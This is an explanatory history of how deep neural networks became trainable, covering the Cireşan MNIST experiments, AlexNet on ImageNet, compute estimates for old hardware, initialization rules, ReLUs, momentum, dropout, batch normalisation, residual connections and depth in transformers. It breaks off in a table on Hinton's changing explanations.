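Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), a group in Switzerland, asked whether deep plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and there is no convolution, had really failed or just needed more training. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they trained five such networks on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation and no pretraining. Before each pass, their program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 digits, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

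| Hidden layers | Units in each | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1,000 each | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The graphics card trained networks about 40 times as fast as the ordinary processor in the same computer. Without it, the best network would have taken more than six months to train. The same group later lowered the error to 0.31 per cent by combining several networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

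The best single network beat the previous record of 0.39 per cent by only four digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The improvement over earlier plain networks is more impressive. In 1998 LeCun's team trained a network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 units, also on distorted digits, and its error rate was 2.45 per cent. The 2010 network with layers of 1,000 and 500 units made about a fifth as many errors. Its second layer was larger and the distortions were more varied, but the biggest change was probably the length of training. The 1998 networks typically trained for 10 to 20 passes through the data, while Cireşan's group was thinking of hundreds or thousands.

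The experiment is weaker evidence about depth. The network with five hidden layers made 14 fewer errors than the one with two, but it also had nine times as many weights. The nine-layer network had more weights than the four-layer one and did slightly worse. The group concluded that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms and software, and their results on these digits support that conclusion.

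### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

Tens of thousands of examples are enough to train a network to recognize digits well. Photographs of objects vary far more, but until the late 2000s most labelled collections of them were no larger than MNIST. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented a much larger one, ImageNet, in 2009, and it grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. They collected the pictures from the web and hired people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Neither the web nor such a marketplace existed in 1989.

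Starting in 2010, an annual contest used part of the collection, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network had five convolutional layers and two ordinary hidden layers, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights. A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. Averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, reduced the error to 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, which classified hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2 per cent. A single network was already 8 points ahead of it, so the extra networks and data don't account for most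 of the margin.

The size of the dataset was essential. With 50 weights for every training image, the network overfitted badly unless its designers took precautions. They trained it on random crops and mirror images of the pictures, which multiplied the number of possible training examples by 2,048. Without this, they would have had to use much smaller networks. They also used ReLUs and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The network was too big for the memory of a single graphics card, so they split it across two. They wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster graphics processors and bigger datasets.

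### How long the Sun workstation would have needed

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long the 1989 workstation would have taken to train the 2012 network. The estimate counts multiply-adds, each of which multiplies one input by one weight and adds the product to a running total. A forward pass needs about one multiply-add per connection.

| Quantity | Digit reader, 1989 | ImageNet network, 2012 |
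|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds in a forward pass | 64,660 | about 710 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Passes through the images | 23 | about 90 |
| Multiply-adds in all forward passes | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total, including backward passes | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time on the Sun workstation | 3 days | 58,000 years |

The figures for the digit reader come from the 1989 paper. Krizhevsky and his co-authors give the number of images and passes for the other network, but not the 710 million, which comes from multiplying the number of units in each layer by the number of connections to each unit and adding the results. The second layer, for example, has 186,624 units with 1,200 connections each, or 224 million. The training total assumes that training takes 2.5 times as much computation as the forward passes alone, the middle of the usual range of two to three.

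Over three days, or 259,200 seconds, the workstation averaged about 100,000 multiply-adds a second. At that speed, 1.9 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds would take about 58,000 years. The factor of 2.5 doesn't affect this estimate because it applies equally to both networks.

Figures from other training runs give the same estimate for later machines.

| Machine | Year | Multiply-adds per second | Time for the 2012 network |
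|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation | 1989 | 100,000 | 58,000 years |
| Sun SPARCstation 1 | 1990 | 280,000 | 22,000 years |
| One 200 MHz processor | 1998 | 5.6 million | 1,100 years |
| Ordinary processor | 2010 | 310 million | 20 years |
| One graphics card | 2010 | 12.5 billion | 6 months |
| Two graphics cards | 2012 | 400 billion | 5 to 6 days (actual) |

The SPARCstation row comes from *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, in which Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network with 98,442 connections for 30 passes through 9,840 digits, also in about three days. The 1998 row uses LeNet-5's training time of two to three days, and the 2010 rows use the highest training speed that Cireşan's group reported.

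The two Sun machines differ almost threefold in speed, so the first figure could easily be wrong by that much. Faster equipment existed in 1989, but even at the signal-processing board's peak speed of 12.5 million multiply-adds a second, the job would have taken nearly 500 years. Memory would have been another obstacle, because 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes. The pair of graphics cards was about four million times as fast as the Sun-4/260, which is consistent with Hinton's remark that computers had been millions of times too slow.

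Even with any plausible correction to the estimate, training this network would have been impractical before graphics processors. A much smaller network might still have beaten the other methods on photographs, but the poor results that LeCun and others had on larger pictures suggest that this would have been difficult.

### What faster machines do not explain

A faster computer carries out the same training steps sooner, so slow hardware can't explain why a deep network does worse than a shallow one after both have trained on the same data until neither improves. Researchers had reported similar results. Tesauro and Sejnowski's backgammon networks got worse with a third hidden layer, and Cireşan and colleagues cite 2006 work by Bengio's group in which deep plain networks seemed no better than shallow ones.

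One reply is that the deep networks had not trained for long enough. The 2010 experiment partly supports this, since networks with up to nine hidden layers did learn when they had enough time. But a convincing demonstration needed much less computing than the record did. Networks with up to 12 million weights reached an error below 1 per cent in less than two hours on the graphics card. An ordinary processor, 40 times slower, would have taken about three days, as long as LeCun's group had waited in 1989. A 1998 processor, at least 20 times slower again, would have taken two months or more. Somebody could therefore have shown several years before 2010 that deep plain networks worked on MNIST, without a graphics card.

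Better methods could also save as much time as a better machine. In 1989 LeCun's group mentioned that Alex Waibel's speech network, with about 18,000 connections, had taken 18 days to train on an Alliant mini-supercomputer. *Modularity and Scaling in Large Phonemic Neural Networks* (Waibel, Sawai and Shikano, 1988) devoted a section to training time, and Waibel suggested building large networks out of small ones trained separately. In *Fast Back-Propagation Learning Methods for Neural Networks in Speech*, Haffner, Waibel and colleagues (1988) instead changed the learning method, updating the weights more often, using a steeper measure of error and taking the largest steps that did not overshoot. A network that distinguished the sounds b, d and g then trained in less than a minute on an Alliant computer. One that recognised all the Japanese consonants took an hour and got 96.7 per cent right.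 The 18 days may refer to a different task, so the exact saving is uncertain, though clearly large.

The starting weights in the 2010 experiment also happened to suit its networks. Cireşan's group drew them at random between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a typical size of 0.029, and the activation function had a slope of 1.14 at its centre. Because random contributions partly cancel, the error signal changes at each layer by a factor of about √n × 0.029 × 1.14, where n is the number of units in the layer above. For layers of 1,000 units the factor is 1.04, so at the start of training the signal passes back through the nine hidden layers almost unchanged. For layers of 100 units it would be 0.33, and the signal would shrink about 7,000-fold. Anyone who used the same range of weights with narrow layers would probably have concluded that deep networks didn't work, no matter how fast their computer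 was.

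## The training improvements that made deep networks usable

Between 2006 and 2015, researchers found several ways to train deep networks without depending on a lucky choice of starting weights. Most were small changes to the network or the training program, and nearly all had precursors from the 1990s or earlier.

### Pretraining one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided training all the layers at once. They built their network from restricted Boltzmann machines, each of which has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Units in the same layer are not connected, so once the visible units hold an image, the program can set all the hidden units in one step. The original Boltzmann machine needed a long wait for its units to settle.

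Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The visible units take the values of a training image, and each hidden unit switches on or off at random, as in the original machine.
2. The program uses the hidden units to reconstruct the image, then sets the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Each weight goes up a little if its two units were on together with the real image, and down by the same amount if they were on together with the reconstruction.

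On average, the weights stop changing when the reconstructions have the same patterns as the real images. The program then freezes these weights and uses the hidden units' outputs as the data for a second restricted Boltzmann machine, and so on up the network. A final stage adjusts all the weights together. In 2006 it used a method related to the Boltzmann machine, but later researchers usually used backpropagation.

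The 2006 network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. It misread 1.25 per cent of the MNIST test digits. Hinton and colleagues compared this with 1.5 per cent for the best backpropagation networks not designed specially for images, and 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM from 1995 had already reached 1.1 per cent, so the new method did not set a record. It mattered because a network with three hidden layers had trained well without convolution, which many researchers thought impossible.

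None of the parts was entirely new. Paul Smolensky had described the restricted Boltzmann machine in 1986, Hinton had published the short training cycle in 2002, and Ivakhnenko and Lapa had built networks one layer at a time in the 1960s.

### Why researchers dropped pretraining

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a much larger scale. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, using up to 400 sets of random starting weights for each design. Without pretraining, the test error rose after two hidden layers, the results varied more and more from run to run, and the networks with five hidden layers failed to train. With pretraining, the error fell steadily up to four hidden layers and rose at the fifth.

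Researchers considered three explanations for why pretraining helped. It might give the weights a better range of sizes, help gradient descent reach a lower training error, or guide the network towards features that also work on new examples. To test the first, they drew random weights with the same distribution of sizes that pretraining had produced, and concluded that size alone did not explain the benefit. They favoured the third explanation. Networks with one hidden layer had a higher training error after pretraining but did better on the test digits, as one would expect if pretraining mainly prevented overfitting.

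The comparison between networks with and without pretraining had a weakness, because those without it started from random weights set by a rule that turned out to be poor. This rule probably caused some of the difficulty in training them with many layers.

Pretraining is most useful when labels are scarce. A label that picks one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the 60,000 labels of MNIST carry about 200,000 bits, far too few to determine 1.7 million weights. The images contain much more information, and pretraining uses it. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton applied pretraining to speech, using four hidden layers of 2,000 units. They reduced the error on a standard test of speech sounds from the previous best of 24.4 per cent to 23.0 per cent.

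Researchers found that they could do without layer-by-layer pretraining when they had plenty of labelled data. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that, on large labelled datasets, deep networks of ReLUs reached their best results without it. In his 2015 slides, Hinton wrote that pretraining was not necessary for optimisation to work, but helped networks a lot on new examples when there were few labels compared with the number of weights. Language-model developers now use "pretraining" to mean training a whole network at once, with backpropagation, to predict text.

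### Starting weights of the right size

The rule that handicapped Erhan's comparison networks drew each initial weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. These weights are too small for a deep network.

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean, so a quantity with a hundred times the variance is typically ten times as large. Suppose a unit adds up n products of a weight and an input, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the weights are independent and average zero, the positive and negative products partly cancel, and the variance of the sum is

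Var(z) = n × Var(w) × (average of x²)

For small inputs, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a layer's outputs have nearly the same variance as its weighted sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by about n × Var(w), where n is the number of inputs to each unit and Var(w) is the variance of the weights.

Weights spread evenly between −a and a have a variance of a²/3. With a = 1/√n, this is 1/(3n), so n × Var(w) = 1/3. The signal's variance therefore falls threefold at every layer, and after five layers the signal is about one sixteenth of its original size. The same calculation applies to the error signal on its way back, except that n is the number of units in the layer above.

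Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed keeping both signals steady. The forward signal needs a variance of 1/n for each weight, where n is the number of units below, and the backward signal needs 1/n with the number of units above. They compromised with

Var(w) = 2 / (units below + units above)

For layers of 1,000 units, the weights then lie between −0.055 and 0.055, compared with −0.032 and 0.032 under the old rule. Cireşan's group had used a range of −0.05 to 0.05, which was close to the better one.

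With the old initialization rule, if the layers have equal width, weights throughout the network start with gradients of similar size. A weight's gradient depends on both its input and the error signal. Near the bottom of the network, the inputs are large and the error signals small, while near the top the reverse is true, so the two effects cancel. Deeper networks start with smaller gradients. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to measure similar gradients across layers until their formula explained it. During training, the gradients of different layers became less similar in size, especially with the old rule.

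They tested the rules on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, and chose the learning rate separately for each design. One of their tasks, Shapeset, was to name the one or two overlapping shapes in a small computer-drawn image. Overfitting was not an issue because a program could draw as many images as training needed. They also used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

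| Activation function and rule | Shapeset error (per cent) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old rule | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |

On Shapeset, the new rule cut errors by over two fifths, but gains on the other tasks were small. Giving each weight its own learning rate also helped networks initialized with the old rule, but less than the new rule did.

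The sigmoid network did little better on Shapeset than guessing among the nine classes, which would give an error of 89 per cent. Glorot and Bengio proposed that, because the random features in the lower layers are useless for the task at the start of training, gradient descent reduces their influence on the output layer by pushing the outputs of the top hidden layer towards 0. The tanh curve is steepest at an output of 0, but the sigmoid curve is nearly flat there, so almost no error signal reaches the layers below. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the top layer left this state after about 100 rounds of training, but in one with five it never did.

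LeCun and three colleagues had published a suitable rule in 1998. *Efficient BackProp* recommended giving the weights a typical size of 1/√n, which means a variance of 1/n. The old rule used 1/√n as the largest size a weight could have, which accounts for the missing factor of three. Changing the rule requires no extra computation.

### Rectified linear units

A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for positive sums, so an active unit, unlike a sigmoid or tanh unit, doesn't shrink the error signal however large its input is. Kunihiko Fukushima used the function in a model of vision in 1969, but it became popular only after Vinod Nair and Hinton used it in 2010. Krizhevsky's team reported that a small convolutional network reached a training error of 25 per cent on CIFAR-10 six times as fast with ReLUs as with tanh.

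The main worry about the ReLU was that a unit whose sum is negative for every training example gets no gradient and stays off. This has not prevented large networks from learning, since each example switches on many other units, but it can still have a small measurable effect, positive or negative. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) gave the ReLU a slope for negative sums that the network could adjust. In a network with 13 hidden layers, this lowered the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong from 33.8 to 32.6 per cent.

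"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" (2015) derived a rule for the starting weights of ReLU networks. At the start of training, a unit's sum is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the sums by ½ × n × Var(w), where n is the number of inputs to each unit and Var(w) is the variance of the weights. To keep the variance of the sums steady, the weights need a variance of 2/n. The next table compares the initialization rules for layers of equal width.

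| Rule | Variance of each weight | Typical weight if n is 1,000 | Variance kept by a tanh layer | Variance kept by a ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1/(3n) | 0.018 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Glorot and Bengio | 1/n | 0.032 | 1 | 1/2 |
| He and colleagues | 2/n | 0.045 | 2 | 1 |

In a ReLU network with 29 hidden layers, Glorot and Bengio's rule for setting initial weights would shrink the signal about 23,000-fold. Kaiming He and colleagues trained such a network with that rule and with their own. The network learned with the new rule but made no progress with the old one. In networks with 13 hidden layers the choice hardly mattered, and the error was 33.8 per cent with the new rule and 33.9 per cent with the old one.

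The calculation also explained why the designers of the VGG networks, which did well in the 2014 ImageNet contest, could not train their deeper versions from random weights with a fixed typical size of 0.01. They had to train a shallower network first and build the deeper one around it. By He and colleagues' formula, weights of that size would make the gradient about 17,000 times too small after it passed back through one of the VGG networks.

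Correct starting weights made very deep networks trainable, but the added depth did not make them more accurate. A network with 29 hidden layers had an error rate of 38.6 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for one with 13.

### Momentum

Momentum is a change to gradient descent that Boris Polyak proposed in 1964. The program keeps a velocity v for each weight and updates both at every step:

v ← μ × v − learning rate × gradient

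w ← w + v

The momentum constant μ is between 0 and 1, and 0 gives ordinary gradient descent. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and μ is 0.9. If the gradient stays at 1, the steps grow from 0.01 to 0.1. If it alternates between 1 and −1, their size settles at about 0.005. Momentum therefore speeds up movement along a gently sloping valley and damps the bouncing from side to side.

Momentum helps with the poor conditioning of deep networks. Polyak showed that if the curvature in the steepest direction is R times that in the flattest, momentum can reduce the number of steps by a factor of about √R. In the earlier example, where R was a million, that would cut 700,000 steps to about 700.

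Researchers commonly trained neural networks with momentum in the 1980s, as Tesauro and Janssens did on parity. Momentum lost favour in the 1990s because theory showed that it had no advantage in the last phase of training, when noise in the gradient estimates matters most. Experiments confirmed this, and some researchers, including LeCun and colleagues in 1998, played down its benefits.

Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, argued that most of the training time in deep networks goes into an early phase, when the useful directions persist over many steps, whereas the theory dealt with a later phase. They trained deep autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. These had 7 to 11 layers of sigmoid units and were among the deepest described at the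 time. Each run took 750,000 steps, during which the momentum coefficient μ rose gradually to a maximum. The table gives the training error on three sets of images.

| Largest μ | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.73 | 8.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.074 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free method | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

The runs with momentum used Yurii Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient at the point to which the velocity is about to move the weights. It usually did a little better than Polyak's version. The Hessian-free method is much more complicated and also uses the curvature of the error surface. James Martens, a co-author, had used it in 2010 to train deep networks without pretraining, and his success had suggested that gradient descent was inadequate for training them.

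Momentum cut the training error by about two thirds to five sixths, enough to bring simple gradient descent close to a more complicated method. But momentum could not train networks with badly chosen starting weights, and networks with well-chosen weights did much worse without it. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor initialisation.

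### Dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting but doesn't help the early layers learn. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half. A unit can't rely on particular other units being present, so it has to compute something useful alongside many different combinations of units.

In his slides, Hinton also describes dropout as a computationally efficient way to average many networks. A layer of 800 hidden units has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible subsets, and training samples a tiny fraction of them, all sharing the same weights. For testing, the program uses every unit but halves the outgoing weights, because twice as many units are active as during training. This gives exactly the geometric mean of all the subsets' predictions in a network with one hidden layer, and an approximation of it in deeper networks.

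Hinton, Nitish Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. The best earlier result for a plain network on MNIST, without pretraining or distorted copies of the digits, was 160 errors, by Simard's team. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and randomly removing a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. Krizhevsky's ImageNet network used dropout in its two fully connected hidden layers, which held most of its weights. Without dropout the network overfitted substantially, but using it roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

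Stephen Hanson proposed a method related to dropout in 1990, which made the weights vary at random during training. Computers of that time could easily have run dropout. But it is most useful for networks with far more weights than their training data seems to justify, and the usual advice in the 1990s was against building such networks.

### Batch normalisation

Good starting weights keep the signal steady only at the start of training. As the weights change, the sums entering each layer can drift, and in a sigmoid network they may end up on the flat parts of the curve. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) dealt with this by rescaling the sums at every training step.

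The program processes the training examples in small groups, called mini-batches. For each unit, it calculates the mean and variance of the unit's sums over the mini-batch, subtracts the mean from each sum, and divides the result by the square root of the variance. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives the sums 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.0003 at 8 and 0.16 at 1.34, so with normalisation the unit passes back much more of the error signal.

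The program then multiplies the result by γ and adds β, two numbers it learns along with the weights. These let the network undo the normalisation wherever that works better. The gradient calculation includes the mean and variance. Otherwise, training could keep raising a unit's bias indefinitely without affecting the error, because the normalisation would cancel each change. After training, the program uses fixed averages instead of each mini-batch's mean and variance, so its answer for one image does not depend on the others.

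Normalisation also makes a network less sensitive to the size of its weights. Doubling all the weights into a unit doubles the mean and standard deviation of its sums along with the sums themselves, so the normalised values stay the same. The gradient for those weights halves, which slows their further growth. Training can therefore use a much higher learning rate without diverging.

Ioffe and Szegedy applied batch normalization to Inception, a large convolutional network from Google, and counted the training steps it needed to correctly classify 72.2 per cent of a set of ImageNet pictures.

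| Network | Steps to reach 72.2 per cent (millions) | Best accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 | 72.2 |
| With batch normalisation | 13.3 | 72.7 |
| With 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 | 73.0 |
| With 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 | 74.8 |
| With sigmoids in place of ReLUs, 5 times the learning rate | never | 69.8 |

Normalisation alone cut the number of training steps by more than half. The fourteenfold saving came from combining it with a higher learning rate and several other changes, such as removing dropout. Raising the learning rate fivefold without normalisation made the weights grow too large for the computer to store. Historically, the most striking result was with sigmoids, the older activation function. The sigmoid network never did better than chance without normalisation, classifying about one picture in a thousand correctly,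 but with it came within about 3 percentage points of the ReLU version.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked because each layer no longer had to keep adapting to changes in the layers below. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues cast doubt on this by adding random noise after the normalisation. The noise kept the distribution of each layer's inputs shifting, but the network still trained about as well. The researchers found that normalisation makes the error surface smoother, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to how the error will change after a step.

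Batch normalisation builds on a recommendation in *Efficient BackProp* to give every input to a network a mean of zero and a similar variance. Ioffe and Szegedy extended this to the inputs of every layer. Their method needs several examples at once, because a mini-batch of one example has no variance, and *Normalization Propagation* (2016) lists this among its drawbacks. Layer normalisation, from 2016, avoids the problem by computing the mean and variance over the units of a layer for a single example. Layer normalisation and a simpler relative, RMSNorm, are the most widely used kinds today, according to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025).

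### Deeper networks with higher training error

By 2015, good starting weights and normalisation had made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, but beyond a certain point adding layers still made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared convolutional networks with 17 and 33 hidden layers on ImageNet (18 and 34 layers in the paper's count, which includes the output layer). Both used ReLUs, batch normalisation and the 2015 rule for starting weights. The deeper network got 28.54 per cent of the pictures wrong with its first guess, compared with 27.94 per cent for the shallower one.

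The deeper network also had a higher error on its training pictures throughout training, so the cause was not overfitting, which would have produced a lower training error and a higher test error. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one exactly if the 17 trained layers were copied into it and the other 16 were set to pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good, even with three times as many training steps.

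Kaiming He and colleagues considered vanishing gradients an unlikely cause. Normalisation kept the forward signals at a healthy size, and they checked that the backward gradients were too. They guessed that very deep plain networks might learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later study. Their measurement does not rule out poor conditioning, since a gradient of normal overall size can still have shrunk in most directions.

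The effect appeared on ImageNet and also on CIFAR-10, where a plain network with 55 hidden layers had a higher training error than one with 19, and one with 109 had an error above 60 per cent.

### Residual connections

The solution they could construct by hand suggested a remedy. Extra layers should at least be able to pass their input on unchanged, but this is hard for ordinary layers to learn, since it requires a precise pattern of weights. A residual connection makes it the easy case. It adds the input of a group of layers to their output:

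y = F(x) + x

The block outputs F(x) + x, where x is the input and F is the function its layers compute, usually two or three convolutions. If the best output is x unchanged, the weights in F only have to go to zero. Otherwise the layers learn a correction to x. The shortcut has no weights and requires only an addition.

The shortcut also changes the backward pass. In a chain of single units, an ordinary group of layers with slope F′ multiplies the error signal by F′, while a residual group multiplies it by 1 + F′. If F′ is 0.1 in each of 16 groups, the ordinary chain multiplies the signal by 10⁻¹⁶ and the residual chain multiplies it by about 4.6. With many units, F′ becomes a matrix. If its entries are small, the residual group scales all directions by roughly the same amount, so multiplying many groups together favours some directions less strongly than in an ordinary chain. Normalisation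 corrects the size of the signal but not these differences between directions, which may be why residual connections helped networks that already used normalisation.

He and colleagues added shortcuts to their two ImageNet networks and left everything else the same, including the number of weights.

| Network | Error with 17 hidden layers (per cent) | Error with 33 hidden layers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
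| Plain | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| Residual | 27.88 | 25.03 |

In networks with 17 hidden layers, shortcut connections made almost no difference to the final error, although they sped up learning at first. With 33 hidden layers, they reduced the error by about an eighth. Someone who had tried them in the 1990s, on a network with two or three hidden layers, would probably have seen no benefit.

Adding layers to residual networks now reduced their error. Networks with 49, 100 and 151 hidden layers, which had a slightly more economical design, had errors of 22.85, 21.75 and 21.43 per cent. The deepest needed less computation than the VGG networks, which had fewer than 20 layers. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for the 2012 winner.

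On CIFAR-10 the test error fell from 8.75 per cent with 19 hidden layers to 6.43 per cent with 109. The 109-layer network needed a low learning rate for about the first 400 steps before it could switch to the normal one. A network with 1,201 hidden layers trained without difficulty and made almost no errors on its training pictures, but its test error was 7.93 per cent. He and colleagues blamed overfitting, because the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training pictures.

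Measurements of layer responses showed that residual layers generally changed the signal less than plain ones, and less still in deeper networks. This supports the idea that the residual layers were learning small corrections.

Residual connections reduce the damage from extra layers but do not always remove it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks, averaging ten runs of each kind. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in residual ones.

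Other people had used shortcuts before. Textbooks of the 1990s described networks with an extra set of connections running straight from the input to the output. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber came closest with highway networks, which they published in May 2015, seven months before the residual networks. A highway layer computes

y = t × F(x) + (1 − t) × x

where the gate t is a learned number between 0 and 1, calculated from x in much the same way as the gates of an LSTM cell. When t is 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged. A residual connection is simpler because it has no gate and always lets the whole input through. On CIFAR-10, the best highway network, with 18 hidden layers and 2.3 million weights, had an error of 7.54 per cent, while the residual network with 109 hidden layers did better with 1.7 million. He and colleagues remarked that highway networks had not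 shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers.

Hochreiter's constant unit and the LSTM cell already used this additive path, but researchers did not apply it to ordinary layers with such success until about 18 years after LSTM.

### Depth in current models

Today's language models are transformers, which consist of a long series of blocks. Each block reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Blocks usually normalise their input before doing other calculations. The design combines the two main inventions of 2015, residual connections and normalisation. Models with dozens of blocks train reliably, but the later blocks often contribute little.

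In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found that nearly half the layers in several popular families of models were less effective than expected. They traced the cause to the way normalisation interacts with the residual stream. In a simplified calculation where each block adds an independent contribution with a variance of 1, the stream has a variance of 100 after 100 blocks and is typically 10 in size. Normalisation then divides the next block's input by 10, so a small change in the stream has only a tenth of the effect on that block. The block's own contribution is also small beside the total. As a result, later blocks pass the stream on nearly unchanged. The researchers proposed shrinking the normalised input further in later blocks, dividing it by the square root of the block's position, which limits the stream's growth.

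Making models bigger does not seem to solve the problem of unused depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that they all used roughly the same share of their depth. The share was also no higher when models answered harder questions or had been trained to reason at length. A model with twice as many layers may therefore use more of them but waste the same proportion.

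Other researchers have questioned whether normalisation is necessary. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced every normalisation layer with a simple function, Dynamic Tanh:

γ × tanh(α × x) + β

The network learns α, γ and β. The function handles each value separately, so it needs no mean or variance. With α = 0.5, inputs of 0.2, 1 and 50 become 0.10, 0.46 and 1.00 before scaling by γ. Small values keep roughly their proportions and extreme ones shrink, as under normalisation. Networks using the function did about as well as normalised ones. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search for a better function of the same kind, which led to another S-shaped curve, the error function. The error function did better than both normalisation and Dynamic Tanh on tasks including image recognition, speech and DNA sequences, apparently because it generalised better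 rather than fitting the training data more closely.

In a deep network of the 1990s, an S-shaped function in every block would have made the gradient vanish. A transformer puts this function on the side branch of each residual connection, so the error signal can travel back along the main path without passing through it.

Some groups have changed the residual connection itself. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones that every layer mixes with a learned matrix. This gives information more routes through the network, but it also brings back the long product of matrices. *xHC* (2026) explains that the combined mixing across many layers can amplify or weaken signals.

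The Chinese company DeepSeek found that hyper-connections made training severely unstable in large models. Its remedy, described in *mHC* (2025), requires that the mixing matrices have no negative entries and that every row and column add up to 1. For two streams, a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns stream values of 3 and 1 into 2.8 and 1.2, which still total 4. The mixing alone can't make the total grow or shrink, however many layers apply such matrices.

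The restriction applies to the mixing but not to what each layer adds, which can cause other problems. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four parallel streams that uses DeepSeek's design but changes the scale at which layers write their results back, because repeated amplification could produce extreme values in very deep networks. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) keeps the restricted mixing but gives different streams different training objectives to see how information then moves through the layers.

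## Better methods or bigger machines: which ended the gap

In 2015, Hinton blamed the failure of backpropagation in 1986 on small datasets, slow computers, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong activation function. This was at least his fourth account of the failure in nine years. He had already given some of the same reasons in the earlier accounts, but in 2006 and 2007 he also stressed poor local minima and offered pretraining as the cure.

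### How Hinton changed his mind

In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006), Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that deep autoencoders would work, given fast enough computers, big enough datasets and starting weights close enough to a good solution. They thought all three conditions were now met. The third depended on a method, pretraining, which they used to find the starting weights. Large random weights led to poor local minima, they wrote, and small ones gave the early layers tiny gradients. Without pretraining, their very deep autoencoder only learned to output the average of its training images.

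| Year | Data | Computing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | too small until recently | too slow until recently | starting weights far from a good solution, which pretraining corrects |
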